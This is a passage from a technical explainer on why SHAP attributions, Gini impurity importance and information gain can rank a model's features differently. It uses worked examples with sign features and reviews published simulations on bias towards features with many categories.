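Impurity importance equals the Shapley value of label information, and SAGE with an optimal model, if:

- **There is unlimited data.** Every real forest violates this, and finite samples add biases of their own.
- **There are enough trees for every order of the features to appear.** A large forest can come close when there are few features.
- **Each split uses a feature picked at random.** Ordinary forests violate this whenever they choose the best of several candidates, and the result is masking.
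- **Each split makes one group per value of a categorical feature.** Ordinary trees make two groups at a time, which is the same thing only for features with two values.
- **Trees grow until no feature can add information.** Limits on depth or group size violate this.

Gini importance and mean absolute SHAP must give the same ranking, even with best-split trees, if the data are unlimited, the trees are fully grown, and:

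- **The model outputs the true probabilities, and SHAP explains that output.** A forest trained on limited data only approximates them, and many boosting analyses explain log-odds instead.
- **The features are independent.** This depends on the data, and measurements on the same patient or customer rarely satisfy it.
- **The features do not interact on the probability scale.** Forests do nothing to ensure this, and people often choose them because they can capture interactions.
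- **The attributions of all features have the same distribution apart from scale.** A mix of rare and common features violates this.

Information gain is sure to give that ranking as well if every feature also has two equally common values.

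## Why an exact attribution can rank features differently

An exact SHAP attribution can still rank a model's features differently from Gini importance or information gain. In the examples below, we know every probability and compute every score without sampling, so estimation error cannot explain the difference. Several examples use signs, features that equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, to keep the arithmetic short.

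### A copy that the model ignores

The data may contain information that the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the smallest example. $X_1$ is a fair coin flip recorded as 0 or 1, $X_2$ always has the same value as $X_1$, and the model outputs $X_1$. For a row where both features are 1, the output is 1 and the mean output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features. The expected outputs are:

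| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Interventional and conditional SHAP differ only when $X_2$ alone is known. Interventional SHAP draws $X_1$ independently of $X_2$, so knowing $X_2$ does not change the expected output. $X_2$ adds nothing in either order and gets zero, while $X_1$ gets the full 0.5. Conditional SHAP draws $X_1$ from rows with the same $X_2$, where $X_1$ always equals $X_2$. Whichever feature comes first then adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

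If the label also equals $X_1$, each feature has an information gain of 1 bit. Information gain can't distinguish them because they differ only in how the model uses them, and information gain doesn't involve the model.

Adding a third feature shows how this affects a ranking. Let $s_1$ be a sign, $s_2$ an exact copy of it and $s_3$ an independent sign, and let the probability of a positive label be $0.5+0.3s_1+0.1s_3$. The model outputs this probability without using $s_2$.

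| Score | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, bits | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.029 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Interventional SHAP ranks the copy last, behind a feature with about a tenth of the copy's information gain. If tied features get their average rank, the Spearman correlation with information gain is 0 for interventional SHAP and 1 for conditional SHAP. Two analysts could therefore compute attributions correctly for the same model and data, and one would report no agreement while the other reported perfect agreement.

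### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call interventional SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data". They argue that the better choice depends on the application.

Janzing and colleagues think interventional SHAP is right because a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the corresponding things in the world. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. Changing the number for $X_2$ while leaving the number for $X_1$ alone doesn't change the output of the coin-flip model. To find out what an input does, they would therefore set the known inputs and draw the others from their usual joint distribution. This breaks the dependence between known and unknown features but keeps the dependence among the unknown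 ones.

On this view it is a mistake to credit $X_2$, but doing so does not break the Shapley value's rule that a player who never contributes gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the rule applies to $v$, the expected output given the known features, and not to the model itself. In the conditional version, learning $X_2$ changes the expected output, so $X_2$ contributes to $v$ even though the model ignores it. They add in a footnote that the developers of the SHAP package had since changed its tree explainer in line with their argument, so which version a published ranking uses may depend on when the analyst ran the software.

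The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it evaluates the model on rows that cannot occur, such as one with $X_1=1$ and $X_2=0$. Training does little to constrain a model's output on such rows. Suppose a model outputs $6X_1-5X_2$. On every real row this equals $X_1$, so its predictions are the same as before. For a row of ones, interventional SHAP now gives +3 to $X_1$ and −2.5 to $X_2$, although the model's predictions on real rows all lie between 0 and 1. Conditional SHAP still gives each feature 0.25, since it depends only on the outputs for rows that can occur. The large attributions correctly describe how the formula would respond to a row where the features differ, but whether that matters depends on whether the model will ever be given one.

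Conditional SHAP shares credit more evenly as the correlation between features grows. Chen and colleagues use the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, with normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1, and explain the row where all three equal 1. With independent features, both versions of SHAP give attributions of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$, their conditional attributions are $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$, so both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

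They also fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health survey data on 25,535 people. They used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference as features and deliberately left out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index zero credit. Conditional SHAP gave it some credit and reduced the shares of the other features, because body mass index is correlated with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues suggest this could help detect bias, since a lender might remove a sensitive feature from a model that still depends on it through proxies. They acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

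Two further experiments test which version works better. One uses a logistic regression that predicts loan default from LendingClub data. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their means in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The interventional ranking produced much larger falls. This was nearly inevitable, because setting a feature to its mean in a logistic regression changes the log-odds by exactly $w_j(x_j-E[x_j])$, which is the feature's interventional attribution. A rejected applicant would want to know which inputs would change this particular model's decision, and the experiment does illustrate that.

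The other experiment uses gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues randomly picked 40 of 1,000 genes as the causes and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only some of the features in a correlated group. When they ranked the genes by mean absolute attribution, conditional SHAP found more of the true causes than interventional SHAP at every position in the list, and both beat a random order. A biologist wants to know which genes matter to the disease, and would rather see several correlated candidates than the one the lasso happened to keep.

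Conditional SHAP's advantage in the gene experiment came partly from the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, whose penalty spreads weight over correlated features, interventional SHAP recovered about as many true genes as conditional SHAP had with the lasso. Estimating the conditional attributions took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional attributions suit most applications of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

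*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends interventional values for sparse models and conditional values for highly correlated inputs. In the gene experiment, however, conditional SHAP did better on the lasso, which was a sparse model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between interventional and conditional values as controversial.

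*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version, which accounts for how changing one feature in the real world may change others. In the coin-flip example, the attribution depends on how the copy arose. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, setting $X_2$ has no effect on $X_1$ or the output, so $X_2$ gets zero credit. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, setting $X_2$ changes the output through $X_1$, and the two share the credit equally. This version requires the analyst to know the causal relations, which the data alone may not reveal.

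The choice of SHAP version affects a comparison with information gain most when features are correlated. Conditional SHAP will often be closer to information gain, because both scores reflect the information a feature carries about other features. A higher correlation with information gain is therefore not evidence that conditional SHAP describes the model better.

### Features that matter only together

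The examples of interactions and rare effects below use independent features, so the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP are the same. Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ be independent signs, and suppose the model outputs the true probability

$$P(Y=1)=0.5+0.4\,s_1s_2+0.1\,s_3$$

The product $s_1s_2$ is +1 when the first two signs match and −1 when they differ. Averaged over $s_3$, the probability of a positive label is 90% when they match and 10% when they differ.

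Knowing $s_1$ alone gives no information about whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ match, so the expected output stays at 0.5. Once $s_2$ is also known, the expected output rises or falls by 0.4. Whichever of these two features comes second in the order therefore gets the whole 0.4, and averaging the two orders gives each feature 0.2. The third sign moves the output by 0.1 in every order.

| Score | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
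|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gini importance, random splits | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Information gain, bits | 0 | 0 | 0.029 |

The Spearman correlation between SHAP and information gain is −1. Both rankings are correct, because the model depends heavily on the first two features but neither provides any information about the label by itself. Someone who screened features by information gain and kept only $s_3$ would reduce the best possible accuracy from 90% to 60%.

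Gini importance agrees with SHAP here because it can include what a feature adds after an earlier split. The first two signs together reduce Gini impurity by 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, and random splitting assigns half of that reduction to each.

With best-split trees, the result is less stable. An algorithm that compares all the features splits on $s_3$ first, since only $s_3$ reduces impurity at the root. In the next nodes, neither $s_1$ nor $s_2$ reduces impurity, so the algorithm must break a tie. The feature it picks gets zero for that split, and the other gets the full reduction one level further down. A single tree can therefore give one of two identical features 0.32 and the other 0, though a forest that breaks ties at random evens this out. If the algorithm stops whenever no split reduces impurity, it never finds the interaction, and the tree uses only $s_3$. The tree's Gini importance and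 SHAP values then rank $s_3$ first, as does information gain, but the three rankings agree because the model has missed most of the pattern.

Interactions can also separate SHAP from Gini importance. Keep the same formula but change the strength of the interaction to 0.3 and the effect of $s_3$ to 0.18:

| Score | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
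| Gini importance, random splits | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| Information gain, bits | 0 | 0 | 0.096 |

SHAP now ranks the features exactly as information gain does, and Gini importance ranks them in reverse. SHAP halves the interaction effect, giving each feature 0.15. Gini importance squares the effect before halving it, so each feature gets the same score as it would from a separate effect of 0.21. In general, an interaction of strength $a$ among $k$ signs gives each of them a SHAP value of size $a/k$, but a Gini importance equal to that of a separate effect of size $a/\sqrt{k}$. The more features an interaction involves, the further apart the two scores can be.

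### Large effects on a few rows

The way of averaging can change a ranking even when features are independent and don't interact. Let $s$ be a sign and let $r$ be a rare condition, equal to 1 in 5% of rows and 0 in the rest. The model outputs the true probability

$$P(Y=1)=0.2+0.1\,s+0.5\,r$$

The attribution to $s$ is always +0.1 or −0.1. The attribution to $r$ is $0.5(r-0.05)$, which is +0.475 for the few rows with the condition and −0.025 for the rest.

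| Score | $s$ | $r$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.1000 | 0.0475 | $s$ |
| Mean squared SHAP | 0.0100 | 0.0119 | $r$ |
| Gini importance | 0.0200 | 0.0238 | $r$ |
| Information gain, bits | 0.0425 | 0.0393 | $s$ |

Mean absolute SHAP and Gini importance rank $r$ and $s$ differently, although both are computed from the same effects. Without interactions, Gini importance is twice the mean squared attribution, as the table confirms, so averaging squared attributions instead of absolute ones gives the Gini order. $r$ has the larger attribution in 5% of rows and $s$ in the other 95%.

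Mean absolute SHAP gives rare features low scores. If a feature is present in a share $q$ of rows and raises the output by $b$, its score is $2bq(1-q)$. With $q$ at 5%, even a condition that raised the probability from 0 to 1 would score only 0.095 and rank below $s$. A doctor looking for dangerous conditions may prefer to average the squared SHAP values, while someone who wants to know what usually changes the predictions may prefer to average the absolute values.

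Unlike Gini importance, information gain and mean absolute SHAP both rank $s$ first here, but they measure different things and agree for unrelated reasons. A split reduces impurity more where the impurity curve bends more sharply. Compared with doubled Gini impurity, entropy bends more sharply near 0 and less sharply in the middle. For 95% of rows, $s$ moves the probability between 0.1 and 0.3, whereas $r$ moves it across the middle of the scale.

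The mortality model described earlier also had such features. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) recommend showing them in a summary plot with one dot per person for each feature. The plot shows how common an effect is separately from how large it is.

A later experiment shows how much averaging can lose. Lundberg and colleagues explained a random forest that predicts kidney disease. For each patient, they kept the features that a method ranked as raising the output most, replaced the others with their means, and recorded the model's output as they kept more features. A higher output meant a better ranking. TreeSHAP's attributions for each patient scored 0.587, against 0.270 for a random order. A single global ranking scored 0.243 if based on mean absolute TreeSHAP and 0.242 if based on Gini importance. Both global rankings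 lack signs, a serious handicap in this experiment, but the averaged SHAP ranking was still no better a guide to individual patients than the Gini ranking.

### When a feature matters more and its gain falls

Lundberg, Erion and Lee raise a stronger objection to Gini importance and other scores that total the gains in a tree. They call these scores inconsistent because a feature's score can fall when the model changes to rely on it more. Their example uses two small trees that predict a risk score from whether a patient has a fever and a cough, with a quarter of the rows in each of the four combinations of fever and cough.

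| Fever | Cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 90 |

Model B adds 10 points to model A's output for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more in B. The labels equal the outputs, so both trees are perfectly accurate. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which contains an earlier version of the example, defines gain as the fall in mean squared error, and the figures below use that definition.

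Tree A splits on fever first. Before the split, the best single prediction is 20 and the mean squared error is 1,200. The split produces one group whose outputs are all 0 and another with outputs of 0 and 80, which reduces the mean squared error to 800. Fever's gain is therefore 400, and cough's is the remaining 800. Tree B starts with an error of 1,425. It splits on cough first because that reduces the error by 625, compared with 400 for fever. The later split on fever removes the remaining 800.

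| Score | Fever, A | Cough, A | Fever, B | Cough, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Gain averaged over both split orders | 600 | 600 | 600 | 825 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Cough's gain falls from 800 in model A to 625 in model B, although its effect is larger in model B. Gain also ranks fever above cough in model B, even though the two features have the same role apart from cough's extra effect. Mean absolute SHAP ranks them equally in model A and puts cough first in model B. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that gain is not a reliable measure of global importance.

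The middle row of the table, which is not in their paper, averages the gains from growing each tree twice, once with each feature at the root. Cough then rises from 600 to 825 and fever stays at 600. The inconsistency comes from using a single order of splits, which credits the interaction to the later feature. The objection therefore applies fully to a single tree, and to forests and boosted trees that keep choosing the same feature first, but much less to a forest that varies the order.

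The effect can also be large in classification. In the earlier example with labels $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, entropy importance ordered one feature's scores for the two labels wrongly. The error is worse for the other feature, $X_2$. It is more informative about $Y_2$ than about $Y_1$, both alone (0.016 bits against 0.002) and once $X_1$ is known (0.258 against 0.180). But with best-split trees, its importance for $Y_2$ is 0.016 bits, less than a tenth of the 0.180 bits for $Y_1$.

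Lundberg and colleagues also checked the SHAP values against people's intuition. They showed model A to 34 online participants and told them that a patient with both symptoms had a risk of 80, up from an average of 20. The participants divided the 60-point increase between the symptoms. SHAP gives each symptom 30, whereas following the path down the tree gives fever 20 and cough 40. They report that SHAP matched people's answers better. This supports averaging over orders, but the two symptoms play identical roles in model A, so an equal split was the obvious answer.

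SHAP's consistency guarantee also covers less than a global ranking needs, because it applies only to the signed attribution for a single prediction. Suppose adding a feature raises the output by 10 points in one order and lowers it by 4 in the other, giving an attribution of +3. If the model changes so that the feature lowers the output by 10 in the second order, the attribution becomes zero, although the feature now has a larger effect. The signed attribution has correctly gone down, but in a ranking by absolute size the feature now counts as less important.

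### Importance to a model and importance in the data

Most of these disagreements would be less surprising if the scores had different names. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) distinguish model-centric attribution, which measures a feature's importance to a specific model, from data-centric attribution, which measures how informative the feature is regardless of the model. The two can differ because a model may need only some of the informative features, like the model that ignores a copy, or may overfit and use features that carry no information.

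Lundberg and colleagues produced the second kind of difference in a simulation. From real medical records, they simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. They then fitted a linear model and boosted trees while making the true effect of body mass index more and more curved. Even moderate curvature led the linear model to put weight on irrelevant features, which helped it approximate a curve it could not represent. An exact attribution for this model has to give those features credit, even though they carry no information about the outcome once age and body mass index are known. Lundberg and colleagues point out that a linear model may depend on irrelevant features even when its test accuracy equals that of the boosted trees.

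SHAP describes the model, though the conditional version also partly reflects the data, because it credits features that the model doesn't use. Information gain describes only the data. Gini importance is harder to classify. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* argues that impurity importance describes the data distribution independently of the forest, whereas SHAP depends on the quality of the model it explains. The claim about impurity importance holds for totally randomised trees with unlimited data, where the formula for importance contains only properties of the data. With best-split trees, masking makes the score depend on how the algorithm built the forest, so it describes the data as those particular trees divided it.

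An analyst can also switch unintentionally from testing one kind of importance to testing the other. A popular check on an attribution is to remove the features it ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how far accuracy falls. Gevaert and colleagues left this check out of their comparison of model-centred methods because a retrained model can use other features instead. In the coin-flip example, removing $X_1$ without retraining would make the model useless, because it uses nothing else. A retrained model would use $X_2$ and be just as accurate, so the check would suggest that $X_1$ was unimportant.

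### Comparing a neural network with a forest

A neural network has no splits and therefore no Gini importance. To compare its SHAP ranking with Gini importance, an analyst has to train a forest on the same data. This second model may predict just as well from different features.

Suppose a network has learned to output $0.5+0.3s_1+0.1s_3$, and a tree has learned $0.5+0.3s_2+0.1s_3$. Because $s_2$ is a copy of $s_1$, the two models give the same prediction for every row that can occur.

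| Model and score | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, interventional SHAP | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Tree, interventional SHAP | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Tree, Gini importance | 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Forest with random splits, Gini importance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The network's SHAP ranking has a Spearman correlation of −1 with both the tree's Gini importance and the tree's SHAP ranking. The tree's two rankings agree perfectly, so the choice of score doesn't cause the disagreement with the network. With a forest that uses $s_1$ and $s_2$ equally, the correlation between the network's SHAP ranking and the forest's Gini importance would be 0.

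The gene experiment is a less extreme example. Chen and colleagues applied the same interventional SHAP method to a lasso and an elastic net trained on the same data, and the elastic net's ranking recovered more of the true genes. They note that many models may represent a natural process equally well, and each may have its own ranking.

An analyst can separate the two causes by also computing SHAP for the forest. If the network and the forest have different SHAP rankings, the difference comes from the models, provided that both explain the same kind of output and treat missing features the same way. Any difference between the forest's SHAP ranking and its Gini importance comes from the scores. In this example, conditional SHAP would remove the difference between the models' SHAP rankings, because it depends only on predictions for real rows. It gives 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10 for both the network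 and the tree.

Training the forest to imitate the network's outputs instead of the labels would not solve the problem. It would remove differences between the two models' predictions, but $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equal in every training row, so the analyst could not tell from the outputs which one the network uses. To find out, the analyst would have to run the network on rows where $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ, as interventional SHAP does.

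## Simulations with known relevant features

With real data, nobody knows for certain which features matter, so comparing two rankings shows only whether they match. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that generates the labels and can check each ranking against it. This check may show that two rankings are both wrong even though they agree.

Most of the simulations below mix a few relevant features with noise features and test how well a ranking separates the two. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen noise feature. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0.5 on average, and a score below 0.5 means noise features tend to rank higher.

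These tests measure how well a ranking describes the data. A model trained on too few rows may depend on noise. An attribution that credits the noise is faithful to that model, but the test counts it as an error.

### A row number with perfect information gain

Suppose a table has 200 rows, half of them labelled positive, and the row number is included as a feature. Splitting on the row number puts each row in its own group, which has zero entropy. The information gain is therefore 1 bit, the whole entropy of the label, and no feature can score higher. But the row number doesn't help predict the label of row 201.

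Features with fewer values have a smaller error of the same kind. For example, if 120 rows have coin-flip labels and a noise feature divides them into 20 categories of six rows each, most categories will by chance have unequal numbers of positive and negative labels. Their average entropy is 0.865 bits instead of 1, so the feature appears to have an information gain of about 0.13 bits. A relevant yes-or-no feature that raises the chance of a positive label from 30% to 70% would have a gain of about 0.12 bits with the same number of rows. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) notes that the number of distinct values affects mutual information as well as Gini importance and SHAP, most noticeably when the values are about equally common.

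In a tree, the error comes from the search for the best split. A yes-or-no feature can split a group of 120 rows in one way, and a row number can split it in 119. An unordered feature with four categories allows seven splits, and one with 20 categories allows 524,287. The algorithm keeps the best split for each feature, so a feature with more possible splits has more chances to score well by luck.

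Chance has the largest effect deep in the tree, where nodes hold few rows. If a node holds one positive and one negative row, the row number always separates them, while a yes-or-no noise feature does so at most half the time. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) proves an upper bound on the expected bias of impurity importance that is inversely proportional to the smallest node size the trees allow. Many forests grow their trees until the final nodes are pure, which makes this bias large.

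### Gini importance with five features

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 rows with a yes-or-no label and five independent features. $X_1$ was continuous, and $X_2$ to $X_5$ had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

In the first experiment, the labels were coin flips, so all five features should have had the same score. Gini importance was much higher for the continuous feature and those with many categories. In the second, only $X_2$ affected the label, which had a 30% chance of being positive in one category of $X_2$ and a 70% chance in the other. The average Gini importance of $X_2$ was only slightly higher than in the first experiment, and the ranking completely failed to identify it as the relevant feature.

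Strobl and colleagues also tested permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's column and measures how much accuracy falls on the rows each tree did not train on. Noise features averaged about zero no matter how many categories they had. But scores varied more from run to run for features with many categories, so one of them could still come first by luck. An alternative forest, cforest, which chooses the feature for each split with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories, did better. It worked best on random samples drawn without replacement, because duplicated rows exaggerate chance associations.

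| Chance of a positive label in the two categories of $X_2$ | $X_2$ ranked first, standard forest | $X_2$ ranked first, cforest | Prediction error, standard forest | Prediction error, cforest | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 23% | 37% | 49.5% | 48.8% | 45% |
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 73% | 48.2% | 45.8% | 40% |
| 35% and 65% | 77% | 94% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 35% |
| 30% and 70% | 96% | 99% | 40.3% | 33.8% | 30% |

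The rankings in the table use permutation importance. The prediction errors show that the standard forest's predictions were also worse. Its trees split on noise features, so a score that describes those trees correctly must assign those features some importance.

### SHAP inherits the bias

In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) repeated these experiments with SHAP. When all five features were noise, SHAP and Gini importance both favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. When $X_2$ changed the chance of a positive label from 35% to 65%, Gini importance ranked it last on average. SHAP separated $X_2$ from the noise somewhat better but was still strongly biased towards features with many values.

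This is the clearest case of agreement produced by a shared error. Both methods ranked the 20-category feature above $X_2$ because both scores came from the same splits, which looked useful by chance. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation of the ranking.

The Titanic passenger list is a real dataset with a row number, the passenger ID. *Unbiased variable importance for random forests* (Loecher, 2020) found that the ID ranked third among the predictors of survival by Gini importance. Its SHAP score was also sizeable, and randomly reassigning the IDs hardly changed that score. For one passenger, the ID had the second-largest SHAP value of the four features in the model, and ticket class had the smallest.

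The size of the error can differ between the two scores. In a larger test, Loecher generated 1,000 rows with 50 features, the first with two distinct values, the second with three, and so on up to 51. Five of the first ten features affected the label and the rest were noise. The forest had 100 fully grown trees. The table includes a corrected SHAP score from a later version of the test with 2,000 rows, in which the other SHAP scores and Gini importance had the same AUCs as in the first version.

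| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gini importance | 0.10 |
| SHAP, rows each tree trained on | 0.56 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| SHAP, all rows | 0.66 |
| SHAP, held-out rows only | 0.73 |
| SHAP, shrunk | 0.89 |
| Gini importance, best correction | 0.92 |

Gini importance barely improved on the AUC of about 0.06 that would result from sorting the features by their number of distinct values, without looking at the labels. SHAP did much better. Loecher's explanation is that a noise feature's positive and negative contributions can cancel when the forest averages over its trees, while reductions in impurity are always positive and accumulate.

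Other simulations have found the same bias in SHAP. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) reported that this bias grows with tree depth. *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) simulated trials in which some biomarkers predict who benefits from a treatment, and found that SHAP values from a random forest favoured continuous biomarkers. The paper attributed this to the forest's preference for features with more possible splits, not to SHAP itself.

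### Why held-out rows are not enough

The rows left out of each tree's resample can serve as a test set. On the Titanic data, Loecher found that computing SHAP on held-out rows did not by itself correct the bias caused by overfitting.

A formula from *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* helps to explain this. For a single tree and a label of 0 or 1, it amounts to

$$\text{Gini importance}(j)=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_j(x_i)\,y_i$$

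where $f_j(x_i)$ is the Saabas contribution of feature $j$ for training row $i$, the change in the tree's output at its splits on $j$, and $y_i$ is the row's label. Gini importance is therefore an average of attributions multiplied by labels.

Suppose the tree separates the two rows in the earlier node, one positive and one negative, by row number. The output goes from 0.5 to 1 for the positive row and from 0.5 to 0 for the negative one, so the contributions are +0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying these by the labels, averaging and doubling gives 0.5, the node's entire Gini impurity. If new rows reach the node and go left or right by chance, whatever their labels, their contributions are still +0.5 or −0.5. The mean absolute contribution therefore stays at 0.5, but the products with the labels average zero.

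Mean absolute SHAP has the same weakness because it doesn't use the labels. It measures how far the passenger ID, a row number, moves the output, but not whether it moves it in the right direction. When Loecher multiplied the held-out SHAP values by the labels before averaging, the passenger ID's score disappeared.

Computing SHAP values on held-out rows still improves a forest's ranking, because the values are averaged over the trees before absolute values are taken. Trees trained on a row have all fitted its label, so their splits on noise features tend to push its prediction in the same direction. On a held-out row, these splits push in different directions and their effects partly cancel.

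*Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) uses this difference to correct SHAP. The method computes each row's SHAP values once with trees that trained on the row and once with trees that did not. For each feature, it then fits a line predicting the second set from the first and multiplies the feature's SHAP values by the slope. In a simulation with one relevant feature, the first set explained 91% of the variance in the second for that feature, and at most 5% for the noise features. Shrinking the scores this way raised the AUC in the 50-feature test from 0.66 to 0.89.

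Recomputing Gini importance entirely on held-out rows raised its AUC only from 0.10 to 0.28, because small groups look purer than they are. Adding the standard correction for sample size raised it to 0.66. The best version also combined the training and held-out impurities and penalised differences between them, and it scored 0.92. A fast correction from *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018), which removes the bias towards features with many categories, scored 0.68 in the same test. For SHAP, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes a pessimistic score that reduces the importance of uninformative features with many values, but it does not claim to remove the bias completely.

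Whether a correction is desirable depends on the purpose. Loecher points out that the "bias" is a true effect if the aim is to understand the trees, since they do use features with many categories more often and nearer the root. For example, if a bank wants to know why its model rejected an applicant, and the model used the application number, shrinking that feature's score would hide a real fault in the model.

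### Decoys with the same distribution

Gini importance does much better when relevant and irrelevant features have equally many values. In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (2023), Passemiers, Folco and colleagues placed a few relevant features among up to 2,048 in datasets of 1,000 rows. In four of their five datasets, every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the irrelevant features could not gain an advantage by having more values.

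In the ring dataset, the label was positive if two features, plotted against each other, fell on a ring. In the parity dataset, it depended on whether two features were on the same side of 0.5. Two more datasets combined these rules, and one of them also used a noisy sum of two other features. In the last dataset, seven features caused the label and many others were correlated with it. A method's score is the percentage of the $p$ relevant features that it ranked in its top $p$. Where a dataset came in more than one size, the score is averaged over the sizes.

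| Method | Ring | Parity | Ring and parity | Ring, parity and sum | Seven causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini importance, random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |
| TreeSHAP, same forest | 100 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 28.6 |
| mRMR | 100 | 12.5 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 16.7 |
| Ten attribution methods, neural network | 23.5–26.5 | 52.3–54.5 | 32.9–36.2 | 55.3–56.4 | 14.3–19.0 |

mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance) picks features with high information gain that overlap little with those it has already picked. It found both ring features every time, since each is informative alone, but failed on parity, where neither is. Random order would average about 18% on those two datasets, because the smallest versions contain few or no decoys.

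The forest's two rankings did well or badly in the same simulations. With many decoys, the forest often failed to learn the parity pattern, so TreeSHAP could not recover it.

The ten methods applied to the neural network included integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a baseline input, and a sampled Shapley value. Their scores were within about five points of each other on every dataset, although the methods work in different ways. On the ring data, the network was close to guessing once there were more than 32 features, which is enough to explain why all ten methods failed. Passemiers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a ranking depends on the quality of the model. Their network had only two hidden layers of 16 units, so the results are weak evidence of how attribution methods perform on better models.

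### Correlated signals and independent noise

Correlation between features can distort both kinds of score even when every feature is continuous. *Local MDI+* compares its method with TreeSHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one prediction) and the local impurity importance described earlier. In one simulation with 250 rows and 100 features, 50 features were correlated with each other and the other 50 were independent noise. Six of the correlated features determined the signal, which made up only 10% of the label's variance.

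When the correlation was strong, TreeSHAP, LIME and local impurity importance all ranked the independent noise features above the six relevant features. This is probably because the trees could use any of 50 similar features to capture the same signal, so each received little importance. The independent noise features had no substitutes, so the importance they gained from splits that looked useful by chance was not divided in this way.

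Local MDI+ ranked the relevant features highest at every level of correlation tested. A tree's predictions equal those of a linear regression whose inputs record which side of each split a row falls on. Local MDI+ adds the original features to this regression and refits it with a penalty on large weights, including held-out rows in the fit. Each feature's score is the part of the new prediction that comes from its own terms. Local MDI+ also had a consistently higher AUC than the other three methods in other simulations that combined features from real datasets with artificial labels.

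*Local MDI+* also tests the methods on 12 real datasets. It keeps only the top 10% of features for each row, replaces the others with their averages and retrains a forest. Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.25 out of four, against 2.17 for LIME, 2.83 for TreeSHAP and 3.75 for local impurity importance.

These results show that Local MDI+ is good at finding features that predict the label. They are weaker evidence that it explains the original forest better than TreeSHAP does, because its scores describe a refitted regression. That regression makes different predictions from the forest and may depend less on noise.

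### Five meanings of irrelevant

So far, a noise feature has usually been one with no connection to anything. Correlated features are harder to classify, since a copy of a relevant feature is informative but unnecessary. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define five ways in which feature $X_j$ can be irrelevant to label $Y$:

- Marginally: the feature alone carries no information about the label, so $I(X_j;Y)=0$. Its true information gain is zero.
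- Conditionally: it adds no information once all the other features are known, so $I(X_j;Y\mid X_{-j})=0$.
- By risk: the best model of a chosen type predicts equally well without it.
- Functionally: changing it never changes the output of the prediction function. Weaker versions require this only near one row, or only that the slope there is zero.
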